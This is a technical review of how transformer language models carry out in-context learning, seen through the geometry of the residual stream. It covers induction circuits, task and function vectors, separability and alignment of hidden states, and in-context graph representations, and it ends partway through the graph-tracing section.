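# In-Context Learning in the Geometry of the Transformer Residual Stream

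## The residual stream, in-context learning and the tools for studying them

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task or a pattern from its prompt while its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed. A model that receives "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" will usually continue with "Nairobi" without being told to name capitals. Since the weights do not change, the model must hold what it has picked up in its activations, the numbers it computes for each prompt. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, every layer adds its output to the residual stream, which consists of a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. Researchers who study the geometry of in-context learning examine how these vectors are arranged relative to one another and how the arrangement changes as the prompt grows.

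### How the residual stream works

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers follows. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ in two steps:

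$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The next state is the current state plus the attention output plus the MLP output, and the MLP's input already includes what attention has just added. Applying the rule layer after layer gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

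where $h_0$ is the embedding. So the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that attention and MLP layers have added at that position. The model as a whole is still not linear. Each component's output depends in a nonlinear way on the state it receives, and a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 will also change what layers 11 onwards contribute.

These equations leave out normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before each component uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also omits it for simplicity. The omission has little effect on tracking what each component added, because normalisation roughly multiplies the vector by a single number on a given input. The omission matters more for angles and distances.

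An early layer can affect a late one only through this running sum, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. In its terms, a component "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, which keeps some directions and discards others, and "writes" to the stream by adding the output of another matrix. If an early component writes with $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later one reads with $W_{\text{in}}$, the product $W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$ describes how much of the early output reaches the later component directly, even with many layers in between. If that product is close to zero, the early component has little direct effect on the later one.

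The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An attention head, one of the units that work independently and in parallel inside an attention block, often operates on only 64 or 128 of them, so different heads can use separate subspaces without interfering. Information stays in its subspace until a component cancels it by writing its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. But halfway through a fifty-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many signals therefore have to share directions, and a direction that carries one quantity may well carry others.

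After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one fixed vector per vocabulary token. It then converts the results, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

### In-context learning and its three settings

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, distinguish two ways of measuring in-context learning. Some researchers give the model several worked examples of a task and count how often it gets the next case right. Others measure how far the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, falls along the text. Olsson and colleagues compare the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Both approaches fit a definition of in-context learning as improvement on a task or pattern from information in the prompt alone, with the weights fixed. This definition leaves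 open whether the model acquires a new ability or locates one it already had, which is still disputed.

Experiments on the geometry of in-context learning use three rather different settings.

The most familiar form of in-context learning uses a few-shot prompt, which contains several demonstrations (input-output examples) followed by a new input, as in "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →". The task has normally appeared in training, and the demonstrations mainly indicate which task to perform.

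Another kind of prompt is a long sequence with hidden structure. For example, an experimenter might place ordinary words arbitrarily on the points of a grid, walk at random from neighbour to neighbour, and record the words along the way. The prompt contains no instructions or demonstrations. The model cannot have learned the placement in training, so it can improve its predictions only by learning from the sequence which words can follow which.

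Researchers also train small transformers from scratch on synthetic sequences generated by a process they know exactly. They then freeze the weights and test the model on new sequences. Because they know the process, they can calculate what an ideal observer would infer at every position and compare that with the activations. The drawback is that a small model trained on only one kind of sequence may solve the task differently from a general language model.

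### An induction circuit, step by step

The mechanism that researchers understand best is the induction circuit, which predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the prompt. It needs a little attention arithmetic. For the vector $x_i$ at each position, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The dot product between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ gives a score, and the head converts the scores for all available positions into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then adds

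$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. Queries and keys determine where information comes from; values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what arrives.

Take the sequence "apple bird cup apple", after which the circuit predicts "bird".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. At position 2 it adds a transformed copy of "apple" to the stream. The vector there now contains "bird" in one subspace and, in another, the information that "apple" came before. By the same operation "cup" receives a trace of "bird", and the second "apple" a trace of "cup".
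2. In a later layer, an induction head at position 4 forms its query from "apple". Its key matrix reads the subspace in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 stands for "apple" even though the word there is "bird". Query and key match, and the weight goes to position 2. The first "apple", at position 1, does not attract it, because no "apple" came before that one.
3. The induction head copies "bird" from position 2 to position 4, in a direction that raises the logit of "bird".

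The trick, as Elhage and colleagues explain, is that the keys come from tokens shifted one place back. In symbols, write $e$ for an embedding and $P$ for the matrix by which the previous-token head copies. The vector at position 2 is then roughly $e_{\text{bird}} + P e_{\text{apple}}$, and the score between positions 4 and 2 contains the term

$$e_{\text{apple}}^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K P\, e_{\text{apple}}$$

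which is large whenever the matrix in the middle matches a token with itself. The circuit needs at least two layers, since the induction head uses what the previous-token head has already written. Nothing in it depends on apples or birds, and it works on repeated strings of random tokens.

The evidence for this account in small attention-only models comes from the weights and from experiments that removed heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed that heads with a looser version of the rule, matching similar tokens as well as identical ones, produce most in-context learning in large models too. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

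### What geometry means here

The angle between two residual-stream vectors measures how much their directions differ, regardless of length, while the distance between them depends on both direction and length. A subspace is a flat region spanned by a few directions, such as a line or plane through the origin. A model can store one kind of information in one subspace and leave the rest of the space free. A path is an ordered series of vectors, and it may run straight, bend or return to its start.

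Raw values of these quantities can be misleading. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the length of the vectors grows exponentially through the layers, so a distance at layer 30 is not comparable with one at layer 5 unless both are rescaled. The vectors of two random tokens also tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so a small angle between two vectors means little without a baseline. Large variation also does not guarantee influence on the next token. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, a single-author preprint covering eighteen models, reports that the axes of greatest variation lie nearly at right angles to the direction that raises the logit of the predicted token. A large shape may therefore affect the output only indirectly, through later layers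 or at later tokens.

Researchers can also compare vectors across items, text positions or layers. To compare items, they take different words, numbers or tasks at the same layer, usually after averaging the vectors for all occurrences of each item. This average, called the class mean, discards whatever differed between occurrences. To compare text positions, they keep the prompt and layer fixed and follow the vectors from token to token. To compare layers, they follow the vector at one position upwards from the embedding.

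The distinction matters most for oscillations, meaning repeated rises and falls. A code for numbers that repeats every ten is an oscillation over items. A quantity can also rise and fall as the text goes on, or flip sign from one layer to the next. All three could appear in the same model, but finding one gives no reason to expect another.

### Why single coordinates should mean nothing, and sometimes do

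A computer stores each vector in the residual stream as a list of coordinates, but in principle the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. Suppose $R$ is any rotation, and we replace every vector $x$ in the stream by $Rx$, every writing matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $RW_{\text{out}}$, and every reading matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$. Each component still receives $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rx = W_{\text{in}}x$, so the model behaves as it did before, even though the coordinates have changed. Researchers therefore say that the residual stream has no privileged basis. The hidden neurons inside an MLP are different, as Barez and colleagues point out, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would alter the result.

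Rotations preserve all distances and angles, which is a good reason to study those instead of coordinates. *ARO* (2026) notes that RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation that divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, commutes with rotations, so the symmetry is exact. Without normalisation, even a matrix that stretched the space could be compensated for in the same way, and distances and angles would be as arbitrary as coordinates.

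Some coordinates nevertheless stand out in trained models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates at a typical layer reached extreme values. When they applied a random rotation to the trained model, its loss hardly changed. The network evidently did not need its particular coordinates, so the extreme values had to come from something in training. They ruled out one common form of normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm.

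Adam seems to be the main cause of the residual stream's privileged basis. It scales the update to each weight by a running average of that weight's own squared gradients, and because each gradient is squared separately, the result depends on the basis. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) works out the mathematics, but its experiments cover attention weights and small fine-tuning modules, not the stream. Two other results bear more directly on the stream. A forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a small language model that showed no privileged basis after training with stochastic gradient descent, which lacks this scaling. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its averages in a randomly rotated basis, which nearly eliminated the extreme values.

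This complicates geometric analysis. If two vectors differ by twenty times the usual amount in one coordinate, that coordinate contributes four hundred times the usual amount to their squared distance. A few such coordinates can dominate a plot. Deleting them doesn't solve the problem, because models perform markedly worse without them.

### The methods

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers commonly plot the vectors along the first two or three directions, which reduces thousands of dimensions to a picture. PCA describes the vectors without intervening on the model, and its plots can mislead.

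A probe is a simple, often linear, model that researchers train to predict some quantity from activations, such as a word's place in a hidden grid. Probing is also purely observational. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and that a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent.

Ablation is an intervention in which the experimenter removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures how the model's predictions change. A drop in performance shows that the predictions depended on the component. No drop is harder to interpret, because other components may do the same job.

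Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. In the "apple bird cup apple" example, an experimenter could take the vector at "bird" from a prompt that began with "pear" and insert it just after the previous-token head has acted. If the account of the circuit is right, the prediction of "bird" should weaken.

Steering also intervenes on the stream, by adding a chosen vector $v$ so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between average activations under two conditions. Similarly, researchers compute a task vector from demonstrations and insert it into another prompt. If the output consistently changes as predicted, that is evidence that the vector's direction influences behaviour, though the model may also represent the same thing elsewhere.

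## Directions that encode the task in few-shot prompts

In the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", the model predicts the answer from the residual-stream vector at the last arrow, so information about the task has to reach that position. Two 2023 papers, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues), reported that a single vector can carry much of this information. Later work examines how the layers build such a vector, how the vectors for several tasks are arranged, and when a single vector is not enough to encode the task.

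### Extracting and testing a task vector

Hendel and colleagues took the task vector from the residual stream itself. In outline, the procedure is as follows.

1. Give the model several demonstrations followed by a dummy input, and record the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer. The dummy input keeps the answer to the real question out of the recording.
2. Give the model "fast →" alone, without demonstrations, and insert the recorded vector at the same layer and position.
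3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the model answers "slow".

Some researchers replace the original vector and others add to it. The difference is small because replacing $h_{\text{zero}}$ with $h_{\text{few}}$ is the same as adding $h_{\text{few}} - h_{\text{zero}}$.

Todd and colleagues built their vectors from the outputs of individual attention heads. As Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, the method starts with prompts whose demonstrations have been shuffled so that they no longer show a task. The experimenter inserts one head's output from valid prompts into these prompts and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. The heads with the largest effect are the function vector heads, and their combined output is the function vector.

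Researchers score a vector by comparing the model's accuracy without demonstrations, with demonstrations, and with the vector in place of demonstrations. If the vector carries the whole task, it should give the same accuracy as the demonstrations. A vector from a different task can serve as a control, and should make the model give answers to that other task. Researchers also compare the vector with the output vectors of the vocabulary, and often find that it is close to those of words related to the task.

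A successful insertion shows that the vector can trigger the task, but not that the model normally uses it. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) criticize researchers for usually picking candidates from a few layers or components and keeping whichever works. They add that different definitions of a task vector have sometimes led to contradictory results.

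### From the demonstrations to the last arrow

Bakalova and colleagues traced how the information gets there in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their five tasks were copying a word, capitalising it, naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the past tense, and naming an athlete's sport. They treated each demonstration's input and output as nodes and the attention from one node to another as a link. To cut a link, they replaced the keys and values along it with those from a prompt of random words. The separators and the number of tokens stayed the same, so the cut removed information about the words and the task but kept the format.

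The simplest hypothesis is that each demonstration's output collects information from its own input, and the last separator then collects from all the outputs and from the new input. Bakalova and colleagues call this the parallel circuit, because no demonstration receives information from another. They cut every other link between positions and measured accuracy with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | With links between demonstrations |
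|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | not needed |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

The extra links ran from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output, except in the capitalisation task, where each output was linked to all later outputs. With these links, the circuit recovered at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task. Each test used only 100 examples, so the one-point gain on the past tense task could be noise, but the gains on the capitalisation and capitals tasks are far too large to be noise.

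The same circuits also recovered at least 90% in the 9B and 27B versions. On capitalisation, the parallel circuit alone reached only 16% in the 9B model and 34% in the 27B model, while both full models reached 100%. On capitals, it did much better than in the small model, reaching 78% and 80%, compared with about 90% for the full models. How much a task depends on the extra links evidently varies with the model.

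The links between demonstrations lie mostly in the lower half of the network, and the links into the last separator lie mostly in the middle and upper layers. The mechanism is called "contextualize-then-aggregate" because the model first puts each demonstration in context, then combines the information at the last separator. When Bakalova and colleagues located the function vector heads by Todd's method, they found that most of them work on the links from the outputs to the last separator.

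They also tested what these links carry. Replacing their contents with those from other valid demonstrations of the same task did not hurt performance, so the particular words did not matter. Using mismatched pairs, such as France with London, destroyed performance on four of the five tasks. The sports task kept more than 90% of its accuracy, presumably because an athlete followed by a sport is enough to identify the task. The links between demonstrations mainly carried the type of input or output, such as the fact that the inputs are countries, and sometimes the task.

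These links matter much more when demonstrations are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so "put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model still answered 95% correctly, while the parallel circuit's accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, and most of its errors were copying errors. Adding links to the next demonstration raised the circuit's accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to 89.9%.

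Experiments by Bakalova and colleagues suggest that in a past-tense prompt, ambiguous demonstrations such as "put → put" affect how the model represents clear ones such as "walk → walked", more than the reverse. The researchers replaced the activations that the last separator received from the clear demonstrations with activations from a prompt in which every demonstration was clear. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the replacements illustrated the right task. The same kind of replacement for the ambiguous demonstrations had little effect. So the model represents clear demonstrations differently when ambiguous ones are present, in a way that helps it override the wrong task.

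### Separability and alignment

The information at the last position still has to favour the right word over all others. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two geometric requirements and studies them in classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative".

Take $n$ reviews and let $h_i$ be the vector at the last position for review $i$. For a direction $u$ of length one, separability is the share of reviews that fall on the correct side of the boundary at right angles to $u$:

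$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\#\{i \in A : u^\top h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : u^\top h_i < 0\}\right)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of reviews with each correct label, and $S^*$ is the highest separability that any direction achieves. The model's accuracy can't exceed $S^*$, because accuracy is at most the separability along one direction, $E_A - E_B$, the difference between the two labels' output vectors. To answer "positive", the model must give "positive" a higher logit than "negative", so $h_i$ must lie on the correct side along this direction.

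Separable clusters are not enough for the model to answer correctly. Suppose the positive reviews cluster around $(3, 0)$ and the negative ones around $(-3, 0)$, but the output direction $E_A - E_B$ points along $(0, 1)$. A vertical line separates the clusters perfectly, yet the output layer cannot distinguish them. If later layers add $(0, 2)$ to the positive reviews and $(0, -2)$ to the negative ones, the model can answer correctly. The clusters were already perfectly separable, so the improvement comes from their alignment with the output direction. Both labels must also score higher than every other word in the vocabulary.

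Trying every direction is impossible, so Yang and colleagues train a logistic classifier on some of the vectors and use its accuracy on the rest as the separability score. They measure output alignment by applying the model's final output matrix to an intermediate layer and counting correct answers. For directional alignment they use several measures. One is the largest cosine between $E_A - E_B$ and the main axes along which the vectors vary. Another is the share of the total variance in that direction,

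$$\frac{d^\top \Sigma\, d}{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma}, \qquad d = \frac{E_A - E_B}{\lVert E_A - E_B \rVert},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. A third divides the distance between the two class means along $d$ by the variance within the classes along $d$.

They tested seven models on six datasets and report mainly on Llama2-70B with eight demonstrations. Separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while directional alignment stayed low at first and then rose sharply. On film reviews, the main axes of variation at layer 20 corresponded to irrelevant words. At layer 21, "negative" was the second most probable word for one of the main axes.

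Without demonstrations, accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower, but separability was nearly as high. The model already distinguished the classes, and the demonstrations mainly linked them to the label words. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 likewise improved alignment but hardly changed separability. When the experimenters replaced the labels with symbols such as @ and #, the late rise in alignment was much weaker and accuracy fell.

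To find out which heads were responsible, Yang and colleagues set the outputs of a tenth of all heads to zero. Average accuracy fell from 80.57% to 33.11% without the strongest previous-token heads and to 2.50% without the strongest induction heads. When they removed the same number of random heads instead, accuracy was 79.13%. Removing the previous-token heads mainly reduced separability, while removing the induction heads severely reduced alignment but left separability largely intact. Accuracy can fall to 2.50%, far below the chance rate for two labels, because the model can answer with any word in its vocabulary.

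Yang and colleagues then added the outputs of these induction heads to layer 30 of Llama2-70B while it processed prompts without demonstrations. Accuracy rose substantially on their classification tasks, so the outputs also work as task vectors.

This seems to conflict with the Gemma-2 study, but the two results are compatible if the heads find the answers by the format of the prompt, regardless of how similar the questions are. The Gemma-2 study found no sign that the last position attends more to demonstrations resembling the new input. Replacing the keys or queries with those from other prompts for the same task changed accuracy by at most a few points. Yang and colleagues count a head as an induction head if, at the final colon, it attends to whatever followed earlier colons. Such a head only needs to match the separator, and Bakalova and colleagues allow that their aggregating heads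 may work this way.

### Hidden states as weighted averages of task vectors

A function vector represents one task that the model has already identified. Early in a prompt, several tasks may still be possible. Yan and colleagues propose that the model then holds a weighted average of the vectors for those tasks. They test this by training small transformers on sequences from known tasks.

They define the vector for task $k$ at a given layer as

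$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty}\left(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid z = k] - \mu_t\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the residual-stream vector at position $t$, $z$ is the task and $\mu_t$ is the average vector at that position over all tasks. The task vector is therefore a class mean with the overall mean removed, in the limit of a long context. At shorter lengths, the theory predicts

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}, \qquad \beta_{t,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \beta_{t,k} = 1$$

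where $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the current token. With three tasks, the possible weighted averages fill a triangle whose corners are the task vectors. The theory also predicts the weights: $\beta_{t,k}$ should be close to the probability that an ideal observer gives to task $k$ after reading the text so far, which makes the weights a belief state over tasks.

This works only if, once the context is long, the state is the sum of a contribution from the task and one from the current token. Yan and colleagues also prove that such a state contains enough information for the best possible prediction on trained tasks, and that two more transformer blocks could compute that prediction. The proof does not establish whether training finds such blocks.

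#### An example with two tasks

Suppose the only possible tasks are past tense and copying, equally likely at the start. Their centred vectors must sum to zero, so let them be $\theta_P = (2, 1)$ and $\theta_C = (-2, -1)$. Demonstrations sometimes contain mistakes. Let "walk → walked" be four times as probable under past tense as under copying, and let "put → put" be equally probable under both. Leaving out $\mu_t$ and the token's own vector, the state moves as follows:

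| Latest demonstration | Odds for past tense | Weights (past tense, copying) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 : 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0) |
| put → put | 1 : 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0) |
| walk → walked | 4 : 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | (1.20, 0.60) |
| jump → jumped | 16 : 1 | 0.94, 0.06 | (1.76, 0.88) |
| call → called | 64 : 1 | 0.98, 0.02 | (1.94, 0.97) |

The state is $\tanh(\Lambda/2)\,\theta_P$, where $\Lambda$ is the logarithm of the odds. Each clear demonstration multiplies the odds by four, but the steps get shorter as the state approaches $\theta_P$ because $\tanh$ levels off. A clear demonstration of copying would instead move the state back along the same line.

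An ideal observer would give no weight to "put → put", but in Gemma-2's parallel circuit such demonstrations evidently pulled the answer towards copying. Aggregation alone therefore weighed the evidence incorrectly, and correcting this required the links between demonstrations.

#### How well the theory fits

Yan and colleagues tested models on rolls of a loaded die, input-output pairs from a linear function, and Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The models had 6 layers for dice and chains and 16 for linear functions. In the test with three tasks, the task and current token explained at least about 92% of the variance at the end of the context in every layer. The weighted-average formula fitted nearly perfectly in most layers, and the weights closely followed the ideal observer's probabilities.

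To test whether the weights influence predictions, the experimenters replaced the part of each state that lay in the task vectors' span with a randomly chosen mixture. The KL divergence (zero for identical distributions) between the model's output and the prediction implied by this mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. For linear functions, the root-mean-square error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Giving the corners of the triangle the wrong task labels, or rotating them within the plane, left the KL divergence at 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the correct arrangement. The model therefore uses the individual task vectors, not just the plane they span.

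The evidence from pretrained models is weaker because it comes from observation, without interventions on the models. Yan and colleagues examined twelve word tasks from Todd's collection in twelve models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. As demonstrations accumulated, states for the ordinary tasks moved towards the correct task vector, while states for unnatural variants stayed nearly at right angles to the span of the task vectors. The fit was best in the middle layers, except in Gemma-3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also treated three personas as tasks. The weight on the persona in the prompt rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128 statements.

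### When a new task forces the state out of the span

A weighted average of task vectors can represent uncertainty about which known task applies, but it may be unable to represent a task that was absent from training. For such a task, Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the state must lie from the span of the task vectors.

Fix the current token and consider a small neighbourhood $U$ of tasks around some new task $z_0$. For each task $z$ in it, let $\mu_\star(z)$ be the state that the model settles into after a long context. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the flat region obtained by shifting the span of the differences between the task vectors by the current token's vector, and let $k_\star$ be its dimension. Finally, let $d_0$ be the number of independent ways in which the correct prediction changes as the task varies around $z_0$. The theorem, in its informal version, gives

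$$\sup_{z \in U}\ \operatorname{dist}\big(\mu_\star(z), \mathcal{S}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{c - \delta}{L} - \frac{C}{2^{d_0/k_\star} - 1}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's predictions, $L$ limits how fast the prediction can change as the state moves, and $c$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the local situation. The theorem assumes that the states settle down, stay bounded and allow accurate predictions throughout $U$.

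Small changes to the state have only a limited effect on the prediction, so tasks that require clearly different predictions must have states some distance apart. A bounded region with few dimensions can hold only so many well-separated points. If the tasks vary in many more ways than the span has dimensions, some of their states must lie outside it.

The bound is informative only when its right-hand side is positive. Three dice seen in training give a span of at most two dimensions, while the probabilities of a six-sided die have five degrees of freedom. The last term is then about $C/4.7$, and whether the bound is positive depends on constants that the theorem does not specify. The guarantee is stronger when $d_0$ is much larger than $k_\star$. It applies to a neighbourhood of tasks as a whole, so a particular new task could still lie inside the span. It also does not require the new directions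 to be orthogonal to the old ones.

Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare ones. When there were few rare tasks, the models treated a new task as a mixture of known ones. When there were many, the models predicted from statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each face of a die had come up, and the states for new tasks moved almost entirely out of the span of the common tasks.

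Two random low-dimensional subspaces of a large space are also nearly at right angles, so the angle proves little. The interventions are more convincing. The experimenters subtracted the part of the state in the common tasks' span, or the part in a separate subspace that they had found by optimisation on rare tasks. The table gives the damage as a percentage of everything the model had gained from the context:

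| Sequences | Part subtracted | Damage on common tasks | Damage on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | task span | 211.1% | 12.1% |
| Dice | separate subspace | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Linear functions | task span | 83.6% | −1.0% |
| Linear functions | separate subspace | 3.0% | 85.4% |
| Markov chains | task span | 132.0% | 13.1% |
| Markov chains | separate subspace | 2.1% | 99.6% |

Subtracting the same number of random directions did about 2 to 3% damage. A figure above 100% means that the model did worse than it would with no context. In the separate subspace, the experimenters subtracted more than the whole component, which reversed it. This exaggerates the effect but does not explain why the damage was so selective.

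### Recalling trained tasks and inferring new ones

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a similar division in the models' circuits. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed collection of $K$ Markov chains with ten states each. The model could either work out which of the $K$ chains had produced the sequence and recall that chain's transition probabilities, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. Recall needs a shorter sequence but fails on chains outside the collection.

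For recall, the models formed what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer brings in the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

and the second MLP predicts the next state from $\varphi_n$ and the current state. The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector. The MLP in the first layer is essential, because $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. The repeating sequences ABAB and AABB contain equally many As and Bs, so a linear function of the two states in each pair would have the same average for both, even though the order is different.

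To infer new chains, the models formed a statistical induction head, which averages over the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If B followed A three times out of four, the head gives B a probability of about three quarters after A, without a stored description of the chain.

In a model trained on 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues replaced the task vector from one sequence with the task vector from another. The model then predicted the next state using the other sequence's chain, but still from the current state in its own sequence. They show the effect in a chart of similarities to the possible predictions and give no number in the text. Tests with linear decoders also indicated that the vector represented the probabilities of the trained chains rather than the pair frequencies, which agrees with the weighted-average theory.

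The circuit a model ended up with depended on the number of chains, $K$. Below about 94 chains, the model learned to recall them. Above that, the induction head formed first, and recall took over later in training if $K$ was not too large. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated an upper limit of roughly 7,000 chains for this switch to recall, and a second method gave about 5,000.

They explain the lower threshold as a race between the two circuits. Slowing the part of training that produces the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up recall by giving the model the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold. They attribute the upper threshold mainly to the second MLP's limited ability to turn task vectors into transition probabilities.

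Yan and colleagues concluded instead that the switch to inference depends on how much data the model sees for each task, not on the model's capacity, since wider models only switched later. But they used at most 1,024 rare tasks, far below the upper threshold in the other study, so the two groups may well have been studying different limits.

A model can sometimes infer a new task without an induction head. Gibson and colleagues found that in a simplified model without one, the averaged task vector could also support accurate predictions for new Markov chains. The model had to be trained on many different chains, and the task vector needed about as many dimensions as there were transition probabilities, a hundred in this case.

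### When one vector cannot carry the task

A fixed task vector adds the same thing for every new input, which is a problem when the right answer depends on comparing the input with individual demonstrations. In 2025, Cho and colleagues proposed that the model classifies text this way, by copying labels from the demonstrations most similar to the new text. Bakalova and colleagues object that the evidence for this rests largely on similarity measurements and probes. If Cho and colleagues are right, a vector recorded from other inputs could convey the general task but not the comparison.

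The weighted-average formula also fails when the effect of a task depends on the current token. In the last layer of Yan and colleagues' Markov-chain model, this interaction made up 51% of the variance that task and token together explained, and the formula accounted for only about half of the variation in the states. At that layer, the model has to produce different next-symbol probabilities for each combination of chain and current symbol. Their theory therefore applies to the middle layers, and a vector taken from too late a layer may work for some tokens but not others.

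For some tasks, the approach fails at every context length. Yan and colleagues hid a balanced string of twenty brackets among random symbols. To predict the brackets, the model has to track which ones are still open, and the relevant bracket may be far back. At the points where distant brackets had to match, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variance in the states. Knowing the number of open brackets left 58 to 84% of the variance unexplained, while knowing the full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%. The state keeps changing with the history of the sequence, so it never settles on an average that could serve as the task vector.

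The theory can handle some long-range dependence. For Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on up to ten previous ones, it still held once Yan and colleagues replaced the current token with a window of that length. This change doesn't work for the brackets because no fixed window is long enough.

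## Word representations that take the shape of a graph in the prompt

Words keep their usual meanings in most few-shot prompts, but a prompt can also give familiar words new relations to one another. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave random walks over it to Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. As the walk grew longer, the average residual-stream vectors for the words came to form roughly the same grid. Park and colleagues compared the vectors for different words with one another and repeated the comparison at several prompt lengths.

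The experiment draws on conceptual role semantics, the philosophical theory that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts. If a prompt keeps putting "apple" next to "sand", the model's representation of "apple" could move closer to that of "sand", or it could stay close to those of other fruits, as training would suggest.

### The graph-tracing task

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are connected by edges. Park and colleagues used three kinds in their main tests: a 4×4 grid, a ring of 10 nodes and a honeycomb lattice of 30 nodes.

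1. Assign a common word to each node at random.
2. Generate a sequence from the graph. On the grid, start at one node, move repeatedly to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour, and write down each word on the way, as in "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". On the ring, draw random pairs of neighbours instead.
3. Give the sequence to the model and record its prediction for the next word, which should be a neighbour of the current one.

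Park and colleagues computed a class mean for each node by averaging its word's vectors at a given layer over the 50 most recent tokens. A word may be missing from a stretch of 50 tokens, so they ran one prompt starting from each node. They then applied PCA to the class means and plotted the first two components.

### How the layout changes

On the grid task, the plots for layer 26 show the grid taking shape as the context grows from 200 to 400 and then 1,400 tokens. The shape also depends on the layer. In the ring experiment, all ten words were fruits and vegetables, arranged in an order unrelated to their meaning. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as they were on the ring. A longer context made this clearer.

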